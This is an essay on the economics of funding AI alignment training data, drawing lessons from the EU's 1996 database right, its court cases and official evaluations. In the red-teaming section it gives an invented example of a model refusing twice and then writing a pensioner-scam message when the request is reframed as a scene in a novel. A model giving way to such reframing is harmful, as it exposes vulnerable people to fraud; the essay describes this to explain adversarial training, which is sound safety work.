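# What Europe's database right shows about paying for alignment training data

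## Alignment data and the economics of paying for it

Alignment data is human-made data that developers use to train an AI model to behave as they intend, or to test whether it does. Each record is a person's work, such as a judgement about which of two answers is better, an attempt to trick a model, or an answer that an expert wrote out in full. Today, the AI company that wants the data usually pays for this work, and the business is large. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that the revenue of Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for such work, was running at about $450 million a year in 2025.

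Economists have long asked whether private buyers will pay for enough information, and the same question applies to alignment data. Europe once ran something close to an experiment on it. In 1996 the European Union gave makers of databases a new property right, called the database right, to encourage them to produce more. The United States did not, and official evaluations in 2005 and 2018 found no proven effect of the right on European database production. The implications for alignment data depend on who gains from the data and how its makers get their money back.

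### What the records look like

An expert demonstration is a worked answer, or a grading standard for answers, written by someone skilled in the task. For example, a tenant might ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting. A housing lawyer writes the reply a good adviser would give, which begins by asking where the flat is, and adds a marking rule that gives no credit to any answer that states the law without first establishing the country. Developers train the model to imitate the reply, making it more likely to produce the lawyer's text, word by word, when given the tenant's question. Later, a person or another model uses the marking rule to grade the trained model's own attempts.

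Preference data records which of two or more model answers a person judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, scored the pair from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified the score in a sentence or two. In an invented example, the prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. Response 1 is a plain yes, and response 2 warns of bleeding and sends the user to a pharmacist. The annotator scores the pair 3 and writes, "Response 1 misses a dangerous interaction, and a reader who trusted it could end up in hospital."

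A model cannot imitate a score, so preference data takes a detour. The developer first fits a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

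P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by choosing parameters that make these chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible, though it is now one of several stages of training. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can use the result of that check instead of the reward model's score.

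Red-teaming data records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and their outcomes. One record might describe an attempt to get a message that tricks pensioners out of their bank details by asking for it as a scene in a novel. It would show that the model refused twice and then complied on the third rewording, and it would rate the severity as high. In adversarial training, the developer pairs such attacks with the responses the model should have given and trains the model on the pairs. The developer keeps some records out of training to use as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, rates adversarial training as effective but notes that attackers still get through, which is why developers keep needing new records.

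### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Most of the cost is people's time. At the low end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of a project to train reward models, reports that each human comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between 10 and 70 cents. Fewer than twenty trained annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. Skilled annotators and repeated judgements cost more. Wang and colleagues wanted three to five independent judgements on every sample, from people with relevant degrees for the science questions and software engineering experience for the code. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions took part. The team also paid for samples that it later threw out because annotators disagreed too much.

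Copying the result costs almost nothing. Based on the average lengths that Wang and colleagues give, their 40,000-odd samples total about 240 million characters, or a quarter of a gigabyte of plain text, which a home broadband line can transfer in about a minute. NVIDIA gives the dataset away under a licence that requires only attribution. A maker who wanted to charge for it would face a problem that Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, take from the economist Kenneth Arrow. The inventor pays for both the information and the physical goods that embody it, while a rival pays only for the goods, and a dataset involves hardly any. Selling a dataset is also difficult because buyers want to inspect it before they pay and, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, anyone who can examine data can copy it.

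Data is also nonrival, which means many people can use it at once without using it up. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) give the example of medical records and driving data, which any number of firms can use at the same time, and conclude that society may gain when data circulates widely. A good set of scam attempts, paid for once, could make every company's model safer.

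Nonrivalry holds well for training data, less well for test data, and hardly at all for the commercial advantage of having data a competitor lacks. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a dataset's value falls as access to it spreads, and that leakage can spoil a benchmark. For example, a red-teaming test no longer works as a test once every developer has trained on it.

Nonrivalry is also why exclusive rights impose a loss on society. Serving one more user costs nothing, so the ideal price for that user is zero, but a seller who charges nothing can't recover the cost of making the data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) places this trade-off between incentives and access at the core of American intellectual property law.

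### When a right against copying changes the decision

Suppose a dataset costs F to create and brings its maker a profit of p a year for as long as nobody else sells it. Call L the lead time, the number of years before a copier can compete, and T the term for which the law forbids copying. Assume, crudely, that the maker's profit falls to zero once a copier arrives, and ignore discounting. Without a right the maker collects pL in all, and with one, pT. The right then changes the decision only if

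pL < F ≤ pT

A maker will produce a dataset without protection if revenue during the lead time covers the cost, and won't produce it even with protection if revenue over the full term falls short. Protection therefore changes the outcome only for the marginal datasets in between. The numbers below are invented, in millions of euros, and assume a lead time of two years and a term of fifteen, the length of the European right.

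| Invented dataset | F | p | pL | pT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy-law demonstrations | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 | Exists only with the right |
| Coding comparisons | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | Exists either way |
| Scam red-teaming records | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Exists in neither case |

The tenancy-law set is the kind of dataset a legislature hopes to get by creating such a right. The coding comparisons show the drawback. Their maker would have produced them for a two-year head start alone, but under the right it collects thirteen more years of profit, €26 million, from buyers who get nothing extra. The price also deters some would-be users from data that would have cost nobody anything to share, a loss economists call deadweight loss. No law can single out in advance the marginal datasets, those made only because of the right, so whether the right is worth having depends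 on how many there are. Counting the datasets that appear after the law comes in does not settle this, because the count includes datasets like the coding comparisons that would have been made anyway.

Discounting does not change the example much. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, measure a right's term in discounted time. At 5% interest, a fifteen-year term is worth about ten and a half undiscounted years, so the tenancy-law set would still earn €5.3 million in present value against a cost of €3 million.

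The ageing of the data matters more. Gallini and Scotchmer distinguish the statutory life of a right from its effective life, which can end early if somebody brings out a better product that does not infringe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate of about seven years for the half-life of text used to train language models. Preference data may age faster. In 2025, Wang and colleagues already rated well-known sets from 2022 and 2023 as low in quality, partly because the answers in them came from models that by then looked weak. If the tenancy-law demonstrations stay useful for four years, they earn €2 million however long the legal protection lasts, and the right is no longer enough to get them produced.

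The law does not fix p either. Dai and colleagues model creators who hold strong individual rights and sell to a single powerful AI firm. The firm finds it profitable to pay less than it would take to elicit the socially optimal effort, and the markdown is largest for the most original creators. Their model concerns creative work, and real markets have more than one buyer, but only a handful of companies train the largest models. If those companies bargained p down to €0.15 million, the tenancy-law set would earn €2.25 million over fifteen years, which would give its maker no reason to produce it, even with the right.

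### Benefits that nobody pays for

When there is no right, copying stops the tenancy-law set from being made, because a copier takes the return even though buyers would pay enough. The scam records would not be made even if nobody could copy them. Let V be the most their maker could earn over the life of the data if nobody ever copied it, here €1.5 million. Let S be the spillover, the benefit to people who do not pay, such as pensioners who never receive the scam message, and suppose it is €4 million, another invented figure. The records cost €3 million to make, which is more than V, so no business will make them. But V and S together come to €5.5 million, so society would be €2.5 million better off with the records.

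A right against copying would not close this gap, even if enforcement were perfect and free, because V is already calculated as if nobody copies. The maker is still €1.5 million short, and the pensioners who benefit have copied nothing, so the right would not let the maker charge them. A longer term would help only if the records still sold after fifteen years, and records of attacks on today's models will not. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that even if someone could have patented the knowledge that DNA is a double helix, collecting a royalty on every use of it would have been hard. To get the scam records made, either somebody outside the market has to put in €1.5 million, or the law has to make AI companies bear more of the harm, which would raise what they are willing to pay.

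The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of faked intimate images, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that safety research has the large upfront costs and spillovers that usually justify public grants, but also that firms have extensively refined some safety methods themselves. RLHF fits that observation. Preference data makes a model more pleasant to use, and customers pay for that, so V may exceed F by a wide margin. Underinvestment due to spillovers should be worst for data that benefits third parties, which includes a good deal of red-teaming data.

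In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) formally analyses a related problem. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, say travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money, and more safety training data reduces that cost. The provider first decides how much data to collect, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. The agencies may then add data of their own. Every agency benefits from the provider's data, but bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain, so it may collect less than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

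Tsoy's formulas give the size of the shortfall, which occurs even though nobody in the model copies anything. If the provider charges subscription fees and the agencies still collect some data themselves, the provider collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its data carries over to the agencies' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the provider collects a quarter of the best amount for the industry.

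The result is less alarming than it looks, at least for safety, because in that range the agencies make up the difference with their own data and the chatbots end up exactly as safe. The industry does lose money, since each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once. A shortfall at the provider lowers safety only where the agencies have stopped collecting data. However, the main version of Tsoy's model leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the pensioners' losses would be in addition to the losses it counts. It also does not cover catastrophic risks.

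### The laboratory that never sells

A laboratory that orders data for its own model often doesn't want to sell the data. The formula still applies, with p as the extra profit the laboratory's model earns because of the data and L as the time the data stays secret. If the data stays secret for as long as it is useful, a legal term adds nothing to the lead time, so no dataset's cost can fall between pL and pT. Gallini and Scotchmer argue more generally that the case for a formal right may be weak where secrecy, technology or clever business practice already protects an investment, and they include databases among their examples.

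Secrecy also limits how widely the data is used. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data for fear that a rival will use it to displace them. Suppose five laboratories each spend €3 million on much the same red-teaming records. They spend €15 million in total when one set could have served them all, and a small developer that can't afford €3 million has nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about their training data, but notes that this makes it harder for auditors to judge how the data affects a model's safety.

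A property right would arguably make laboratories more willing to share their data, because they could show it to a buyer without losing legal control of it. That would help where the worry is theft, but it would do little about the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe, because the data strengthens a competitor whether it pays in full or steals it.

### Four schemes, and two ways of paying

A property right gives the maker control over copying for a fixed term and leaves the maker to find customers. Gallini and Scotchmer see its main advantage as not requiring any official to know which projects are worthwhile. Firms risk their own money on the projects they judge worthwhile, and users pay rather than taxpayers.

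In a licensing market, makers sell access to existing data by contract. This can work without a special property right, because the contract binds buyers and a password keeps other people out. A property right also lets makers bring claims against people who never signed a contract, such as someone who obtains a leaked copy.

Public funding means that a government or foundation pays the full cost, or the part the market doesn't cover. Gallini and Scotchmer argue that if sponsors knew every project's cost and value, funding from general taxation would be better than intellectual property, because nobody would be priced out to give the maker a profit. Sponsors seldom know that much. The problem is acute for alignment data because the people who best know where a model misbehaves tend to work for the company that built it.

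A commons is a body of data that volunteers, donors or companies contribute to and anyone may use. NVIDIA, for example, has contributed preference data. The commons overlaps with public funding, since a grant can pay for data that its makers then release to everyone.

Prizes and commissioning can each fall under more than one of these schemes. A prize is a payment on delivery of a specified result. It is public funding when a government offers it and part of the private market, alongside licensing, when a company does. Maurer and Scotchmer show that a prize equal to what a right would have earned gives the maker the same incentive at a lower cost to society, provided the result goes into the public domain and somebody can verify its value. A sponsor can rerun an attack on a model to see whether it works, but has no comparable way to check whether an annotator thought carefully before stating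 a preference.

Commissioning means paying for data before it is made. It is also public funding when a government pays and a private contract when a laboratory pays, which is more common. Copying is no longer a problem for the maker, who is paid before there is anything to copy and so needs neither a lead time nor a term of legal protection. The spillover problem remains, because a laboratory will pay no more than the data is worth to it, and at a price of €1.5 million nobody can afford to make the scam records.

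## The European database right and how courts narrowed it

The database right comes from a 1996 EU directive, which obliges member states to write common rules into their own laws. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted it to remove differences between national laws that hampered trade in databases. They also wanted to raise investment, in particular to close the gap in database production between Europe and the United States.

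The lawmakers knew that a new property right could restrict access to information. While drafting, they considered compulsory licences, which would have required an owner who was the only source of some data to share it for a fee. The final text left these out.

### National laws before 1996

Copyright covered databases in every member state, but the threshold for protection varied. The United Kingdom and Ireland protected a compilation if its maker had put enough labour into it, a standard lawyers call "sweat of the brow". Most continental states required originality, meaning creative choices by the author. Some Nordic countries had an extra rule for catalogues.

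A compiler in London who made a complete alphabetical list of dentists and their addresses could use copyright against someone who copied it, while a compiler in Paris probably could not. Being complete and alphabetical makes such a list useful but leaves almost no room for originality, as an adviser to the judges later pointed out in the European Court of Justice case *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021).

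When the Commission drafted the directive, its evidence suggested that the United Kingdom was well ahead of other member states in producing databases. British publishers also had the advantage of selling in English, so the low British threshold may not have been the reason for the lead.

The directive replaced both traditions. Copyright now covers a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. A separate database right rewards investment and requires no originality. Lawyers call it the "sui generis" right, Latin for "of its own kind".

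### What the maker can stop

Suppose a company builds a register of care homes across the EU, with the fees and inspection results of each. The register must first count as a database, meaning a collection of independent items, arranged by some system, that users can look up one by one. The European Court of Justice explained in *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004) that items are independent if each keeps its value when separated from the rest. The register meets this test because one home's inspection result is useful by itself. A film is not a database, because its scenes don't keep their value when separated.

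The company must also have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It might obtain reports from inspectors in each country, verify the fees by phoning the homes, and present the results through a search tool. Money, staff time and equipment all count. The directive sets no minimum amount, but its preamble gives compiling several music recordings on a CD as an example of too little investment. The right belongs to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, so a subcontractor hired to type in the records does not get it.

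Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996), the company can then stop others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of the database's contents. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, and re-utilisation means making them available to the public. A rival that downloads the whole register extracts it, and one that puts the download on its own website also re-utilises it.

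A family that copies the details of six homes has taken an insubstantial part of the register, and if the register is public, the company cannot stop a lawful user from doing that. But the directive forbids repeated and systematic copying of insubstantial parts if it conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms its maker's interests. Someone who copies the details of six homes every few minutes until they have the whole register therefore can't defend the copying on the ground that each part was small.

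Protection lasts fifteen years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database. If the company finished its register in June 2010 and kept it private, the right would expire at the start of 2026. If it first published the register in March 2020, a new fifteen-year term would run from January 2021. A substantial new investment in changing the contents also gives the resulting database its own fifteen-year term. A maker can therefore keep renewing protection by investing heavily in updates, although the directive does not specify how this affects the old entries.

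The directive's exceptions are narrow and optional for member states. They cover private copying from non-electronic databases, extraction for non-commercial teaching or research, and use for public security or official proceedings. The EU added a separate exception for text and data mining only in 2019.

The right is also generally limited to European makers. A maker must be a national or habitual resident of a member state, or a company formed under a member state's law with its registered office, headquarters or main place of business in the EU. A company with only its registered office there also needs a genuine, continuing link to a member state's economy. The Council can extend the right to foreign databases by agreement, but an American company can't claim it just by selling in Europe.

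### The list of runners

In 2000 the British Horseracing Board, which governed the sport, sued the bookmaker William Hill for publishing lists of runners on its website. The Board's database held details of more than a million horses and took some 80 staff and about £4 million a year to maintain. William Hill got its information from newspapers and a subscription service, which had got it from the Board.

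*British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005), an English Court of Appeal judgment, describes how the Board made its official list of the horses in a race. Owners telephoned to enter a horse. Staff typed in the entry, a colleague checked it against a recording of the call, and a computer checked that the horse qualified, so that a three-year-old could not enter a race for two-year-olds. The owner then had to confirm, or "declare", the horse. If owners declared too many horses, the Board followed fixed rules to split the race or drop some of them. It published the list at about noon on the day before the race.

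The High Court in London ruled for the Board in 2001. The Court of Appeal was inclined to agree but first asked the European Court of Justice what the directive meant. Three other cases reached that court at the same time. In those cases, Fixtures Marketing, which licensed the English and Scottish football fixture lists abroad, was suing betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece that used the lists without paying.

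On 9 November 2004 the European court ruled against the sports bodies in all four cases. It held that investment in obtaining data means the cost of finding and collecting material that already exists, not the cost of creating it. The judges relied on the directive's preamble, which describes the directive's purpose as encouraging the development of systems for storing and processing information. They concluded that lawmakers had wanted to reward people for gathering existing information, not to encourage the production of new information.

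The football cases were simpler. The leagues created the data by deciding who would play whom and when, so they had nothing to seek out and little to verify apart from occasional postponements. Listing the matches took no substantial effort beyond the work of scheduling them.

The Board had done more checking than the leagues, but the court held that checks made while drawing up a list are part of creating it. Verification counts only when a maker checks material it has collected. The 2004 judgment held that William Hill had not taken a substantial part of the Board's database, because the bookmaker used a tiny share of the contents and the Board had made no separate investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting that share. The judgment did not deny protection to the database as a whole. The European Court of Justice's press release on the four cases (2004) adds that copying the lists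 race after race could never have let William Hill rebuild the whole database.

A company that creates its own data can still earn the right if it shows a substantial investment separate from creating the data. For example, a league that spent heavily on organising a century of fixtures into a searchable archive might have a claim to the archive.

### The Board's objection

Back in the Court of Appeal, the Board's barrister, Peter Prescott, argued that the European judges had misunderstood the facts. A football league invents its fixtures, he said, but the Board only records what owners tell it. An owner already intends to run a horse before telephoning the Board, which then collects and checks that information. Applying the entry rules did not mean the Board was creating data, he argued, because every database has rules about what goes in. Someone compiling a list of plumbers in Ealing has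 to decide who counts as a plumber and where Ealing ends, but is still gathering facts that already exist.

Lord Justice Jacob called these arguments elegant and rejected them. William Hill had used the official list, which only the Board could produce. Thousands of owners may intend to run their horses, but no horse is an official runner until the Board accepts it. On this view, the Board's approval created a new fact, even if the steps leading to it were mechanical.

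That answer works for the list of runners, but it leaves the boundary hard to find. Lord Justice Pill, who agreed with the result, said he had difficulty with the European court's use of the word "create" and doubted that it was consistent. In one paragraph, the English version of the European court's judgment used "creation" for both producing the data and building the database, while the French version used two different words.

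The industry also objected over money. Cobb and Stevenson (2004), in *Racing*, reported that the Board had hoped commercial licences for its data would replace the levy that bookmakers paid to the sport by law. William Hill's chief executive put the levy at £100 million a year. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the Board's chairman, Martin Broughton, complained to reporters after the Court of Appeal's decision that most existing databases had been "neutered".

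The loss to racing was real, but it is weak evidence that fewer databases would exist. The Board had to know which horses were running whether or not bookmakers paid for the list. It was already recovering only £1.2 million a year of the £4 million cost through fees, and it kept the database going. The levy it hoped to replace was worth about twenty-five times what the database cost. In effect, the Board wanted the right to fund horse racing, and the list was far from being a database that would exist only with that right.

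The rule also limited the danger of monopolies over facts, which lawmakers had left open when they dropped compulsory licences. Only the issuing body can compile an official list of runners, so a right over that list would have been a monopoly over the facts themselves. A register of care homes carries less of this danger, because a competitor can compile its own from inspection reports that anyone can collect. According to the 2018 evaluation, the Commission had recognised this advantage of the rule in its first review, in 2005.

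The distinction is economically crude, though. It excludes the cost of creating data even when the maker has no other business, such as running horse races, and hopes to make a living by selling the data. This is a particular problem for preference data. Broughton's complaint still went too far. The European Commission's *EU copyright law*, an official guide to the directive, lists compilations of legal cases, listings of advertisements and databases of scientific publications as examples of what the right can cover.

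### A test of harm

For some years after 2004, the European court read the rest of the right broadly. In *Innoweb* (2013), it held that a specialised search engine re-utilised other companies' databases when it passed its users' queries to them. A database's maker lost income because users no longer needed to visit its search page.

The CV-Online case raised a similar problem. CV-Online ran a Latvian website of job advertisements. Another company, Melons, copied and indexed several such sites so that jobseekers could search them all at once. Its search results showed each job's title, employer, location and date, with a link to the original advertisement. CV-Online sued and won in the lower court, and the appeal court in Riga asked the European court for guidance.

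In its 2021 ruling the European Court of Justice agreed that Melons was extracting and re-utilising the contents of CV-Online's database, but held that the maker of a database can forbid these acts only if they threaten its chance of recovering its investment. The judges wanted to balance the maker's interests fairly against those of users and competitors, and they noted that search engines like Melons's make information easier to find and prices easier to compare. They left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online had invested substantially and whether Melons endangered that investment.

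The main rule in Article 7, which creates the right, does not include this condition. The judges took it from the preamble, which refers to acts that cause significant detriment to the investment. Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis rights infringement*, a legal commentary, describes the ruling as a break with the court's broad approach to extraction and re-utilisation.

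A job board might earn its money from fees that employers pay to advertise. A search engine that sends it more applicants may make those fees easier to charge, so the board would struggle to show a risk to that income. A copier that republishes every advertisement in full and sells space to the same employers threatens the income directly. The test brings the law closer to the economic reason for the right, since copying affects production when it stops a maker from covering its costs. It also creates uncertainty, because a maker may not know whether it can stop a copier until a court has examined its accounts.

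### Data from machines

The line between obtaining and creating data is especially unclear for sensors. A tractor that measures the moisture of a field could be collecting an existing fact about the soil or creating a new reading. If it is collecting a fact, the manufacturer might own a database right in the readings and use it against the farmer.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, settled the matter for connected products. It entitles users of these products to obtain the data and share it with others, such as an independent repair shop. Article 43 removes the database right from data that a connected product or related service generates, or that somebody obtains from one. EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, points out that lawmakers did this without expressly amending the 1996 directive. Other databases can still qualify under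 the old conditions.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, had not altered this by late October 2026. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 29 May, replaces Article 42 of the Data Act, and its next change is to Article 45, so Article 43 stays the same. The draft also restates an existing rule that public bodies may not use the database right to block the re-use of their data.

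Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council was heading into negotiations on the final text. The package was only a proposal, so Article 43 still applied as adopted in 2023.

### The American refusal

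The United States had rejected protection for labour alone five years before the directive. Rural Telephone Service, a small company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers, as state rules required. Feist Publications wanted to print a single directory for a much wider area and asked eleven telephone companies to license their listings, but Rural refused, the only one to do so. Feist used Rural's listings anyway, and its directory included four fake entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

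The Supreme Court found for Feist in 1991. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that facts are not original to the person who finds them, so nobody can own them through copyright, however hard they were to collect. A compiler can have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but listing every subscriber alphabetically is not original. The Court also held that the Constitution requires originality for copyright. Congress therefore could not bring back "sweat of the brow" protection by amending copyright law. It would have had to rely on a different power, such as its power to regulate commerce.

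Members of Congress tried several times to protect databases another way. The first bill, introduced two months after Europe adopted its directive, proposed a right lasting 25 years. In 1998 the House of Representatives passed a bill against harmful copying of databases and included it in its version of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. Bills in 1999, 2003 and 2004 also failed. Database publishers argued for legislation partly because Europe would not protect American databases unless the United States offered comparable protection. Scientists, libraries and many technology companies opposed it, fearing that it would restrict access to facts.

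American database makers could still protect their data by contract. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings from over 3,000 directories. A customer bought the listings on disc and resold them online, in breach of the licence in the box. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence, even though the listings themselves might have been free to copy under *Feist*.

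Some states also offer a narrow remedy against competitors who take "hot news". In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), another appeals court allowed Motorola to send live basketball scores to pagers without the league's permission. It said a claim could succeed only if, among other things, a direct competitor's free-riding would threaten the existence or quality of the claimant's product. Comparing Europe with America therefore means comparing a special right, which the courts narrowed after 2004, with a mix of contracts and limited remedies.

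## Whether the right led to more databases

If the database right encouraged production more than America's contracts and limited remedies did, Europe's database production should have gained on that of the United States from 1998, when member states had to have the right in their national laws. Makers don't have to register a database to protect it, so there is no official count, as there is for patents. Researchers have instead used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue of databases and the firms that sell them. In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission called the directory the best evidence available, though of limited value as proof. Neither its contractor nor the companies and groups it consulted could suggest better statistics.

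### The spurt of 1998

Stephen Maurer, a lawyer and Scotchmer's co-author, made an early comparison in 2001 for Industry Canada, a government department. He used the directory to follow 1,164 database providers in Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the United States from 1993 to 2001, and interviewed academics, officials, lawyers and executives who knew the directive at first hand. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) outlines the study's design.

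Britain, France and Germany had adopted the right, while the United States and Canada had not. The number of companies entering the market jumped in the three European countries once the right took effect in 1998, but there was no similar jump in the United States. European database production also rose sharply, but growth returned to its earlier rate in 1999. Maurer advised Canada to wait until the results of Europe's experiment were clearer.

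A one-time jump could still be worth having. Suppose the right led to 300 extra databases in 1998 and growth then continued at its old pace. Europe would have those extra databases for as long as their makers maintained them. But if publishers had instead held back 300 finished databases until the new law could protect them, the jump would look the same even though the law had only delayed their release.

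Britain's part in the jump casts some doubt on whether the right caused it. British copyright already protected databases that took only labour to make, so the directive should have changed less for a British maker than for a French one. British makers gained protection in the rest of Europe, which may have encouraged some of them. But anything else that reached all three countries at about the same time, such as the spread of the internet among European businesses, would explain the pattern just as well.

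American firms could obtain the right by moving some of their operations to Europe or finding a European partner. Maurer and two colleagues reported that commercial bioinformatics companies, which had the most to lose from copying, had decided that the extra protection wasn't worth the disruption. This suggests that they valued the right at less than the cost of a modest reorganisation.

### Europe falls behind

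The Commission published its first evaluation in December 2005. According to Copyright Evidence's summary of it, *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, the directory had 3,092 entries from the EU in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. The evaluation concluded that database production had returned to its level before the directive and that the right had "no proven impact" on it.

The year 1998 is a questionable baseline for the period before the directive, because it was the first year of the right in countries that met the deadline and also the year of the spurt Maurer described. If that year's 3,092 entries already included some of the new databases, Europe's count in 2004 was still a little above its true level before the directive.

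The evaluation also found that Europe's share of the directory fell from 33% to 24% between 2002 and 2004, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. In 2018 the Commission added counts for 2013. Dividing the European figure by the American one gives a ratio for each year.

| Year | Europe | United States | European databases per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 33% of entries | 62% of entries | 53 |
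| 2004 | 24% of entries | 72% of entries | 33 |
| 2013 | 4,684 entries | 14,604 entries | 32 |

Between 2002 and 2004, Europe went from having about half as many databases as the United States to about a third as many, and the ratio was almost the same in 2013. Both had more databases by then. If the 2004 shares and the 2004 EU count cover the same countries, the United States had about 9,300 entries in 2004, so the number of entries grew by roughly 51% in Europe and 57% in the United States between 2004 and 2013.

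Lawmakers had wanted the database right to close Europe's gap with America, but by this measure it did not. The 2005 evaluation suggested that the right had even held back European production. The 2018 evaluation found that the gap had not closed, but that the directive had not widened it either.

The milder reading is easier to defend, because the timing of the rises and falls is weak evidence of their cause. European entries rose steeply between 2004 and 2008, just after the European Court of Justice had narrowed the right. Timing alone would suggest that narrowing the right helped, but the Commission attributes the rise to publishers moving traditional databases online. The fall before 2004 could also have had a cause unrelated to the law.

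### What makers said about their own decisions

Counts can't show why a maker went ahead with a database, so the Commission also held a public consultation between May and August 2017. Of the owners who responded, 50.8% said the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases. Publishers were the most convinced, and all who answered agreed that the right had stimulated production.

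The Commission's contractor got a different answer from a separate online survey that autumn. Most makers who responded said the directive had not influenced their decisions to collect data, set up a database or check its contents. Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018), in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, concluded from the survey that the right had no positive effect on these decisions.

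The two results conflict less than they seem to. Respondents to the consultation were asked about the right's effect in general, while makers in the survey were asked about their own choices. A publisher could believe that the right had helped the industry and still have made all its own databases without considering the right.

In the contractor's survey, 63% of respondents did not sell their databases, and only about a quarter sold or licensed them for a fee. An institute that gives its data away has no sales to lose to copying, so it's unsurprising that the right did not affect its plans. The survey would have been more informative if it had covered mainly commercial makers, whose decisions the right was supposed to change.

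Both samples were small. The consultation drew 113 replies, 67 of them from database owners. The six replies from the transport sector were identical. The Commission reports that 105 users and makers and 66 experts answered the contractor's survey, while Fisher and colleagues put those numbers at 145 and 92. They warn that the sample does not represent database makers and users as a whole.

In a larger sample, too, most makers could answer "no" even if the right had a useful effect. If one database in ten existed only because of the right, the makers of the other nine could truthfully say it had not influenced them. A survey of existing makers also misses people who considered making a database and decided against it, whether because protection was too weak or because somebody else's right made the data too expensive.

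### Contracts for customers, the right for strangers

In the consultation, 72.1% of respondents said they always or mostly relied on contracts to protect their databases, and 57.6% said the same of the database right. Many also used technical barriers such as paywalls. Experts told the contractor that firms generally ignore the right when they write contracts and seldom use it as a basis for licensing.

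The owners explained that they use contracts and the database right for different people. A contract binds only the customers who agree to it, while the database right also applies to people who have no contract with the owner. Owners found the right especially valuable against web scraping, in which a program automatically copies the contents of a website.

The Commission concluded that database makers see the right mostly as something to use once a dispute has begun, and that it does not seem to be a strong incentive to invest. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it. A maker who expects to win a future lawsuit against a copier can count on higher profits when deciding whether to build the database. In the same way, some shopkeepers would not have opened a shop without fire insurance, even though they claim on it only after a fire.

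The better argument against the right being a strong incentive to make databases is that makers already had much other protection. Contracts, passwords and frequent updates lengthen the time before a copier can compete. The right adds something only where these fail and the maker can identify the copier, prove the copying and afford to sue. Participants in the contractor's workshop complained that proving copying is expensive when the copier has reformatted the data or merged it with other material.

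Holding the right can reduce an owner's freedom to set contract terms. The directive lets lawful users take insubstantial parts of a protected database, whatever their contract says. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that this rule does not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right. The owner of such a database can therefore impose restrictions on customers that the owner of a protected one cannot.

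The right also produced few lawsuits. There is some evidence that this was because people ignored it, though it could also have deterred copying so well that makers rarely had to sue. The library association EBLIDA, in its *Response to the European Commission on the evaluation of EU rules* (2006), wrote that Europe had managed with the directive's wide scope "by almost totally ignoring it". Fisher and colleagues found that many database users were still unfamiliar with the directive more than a decade later. The right cannot deter copiers who have never heard of it, so it gives makers who know this less reason to invest.

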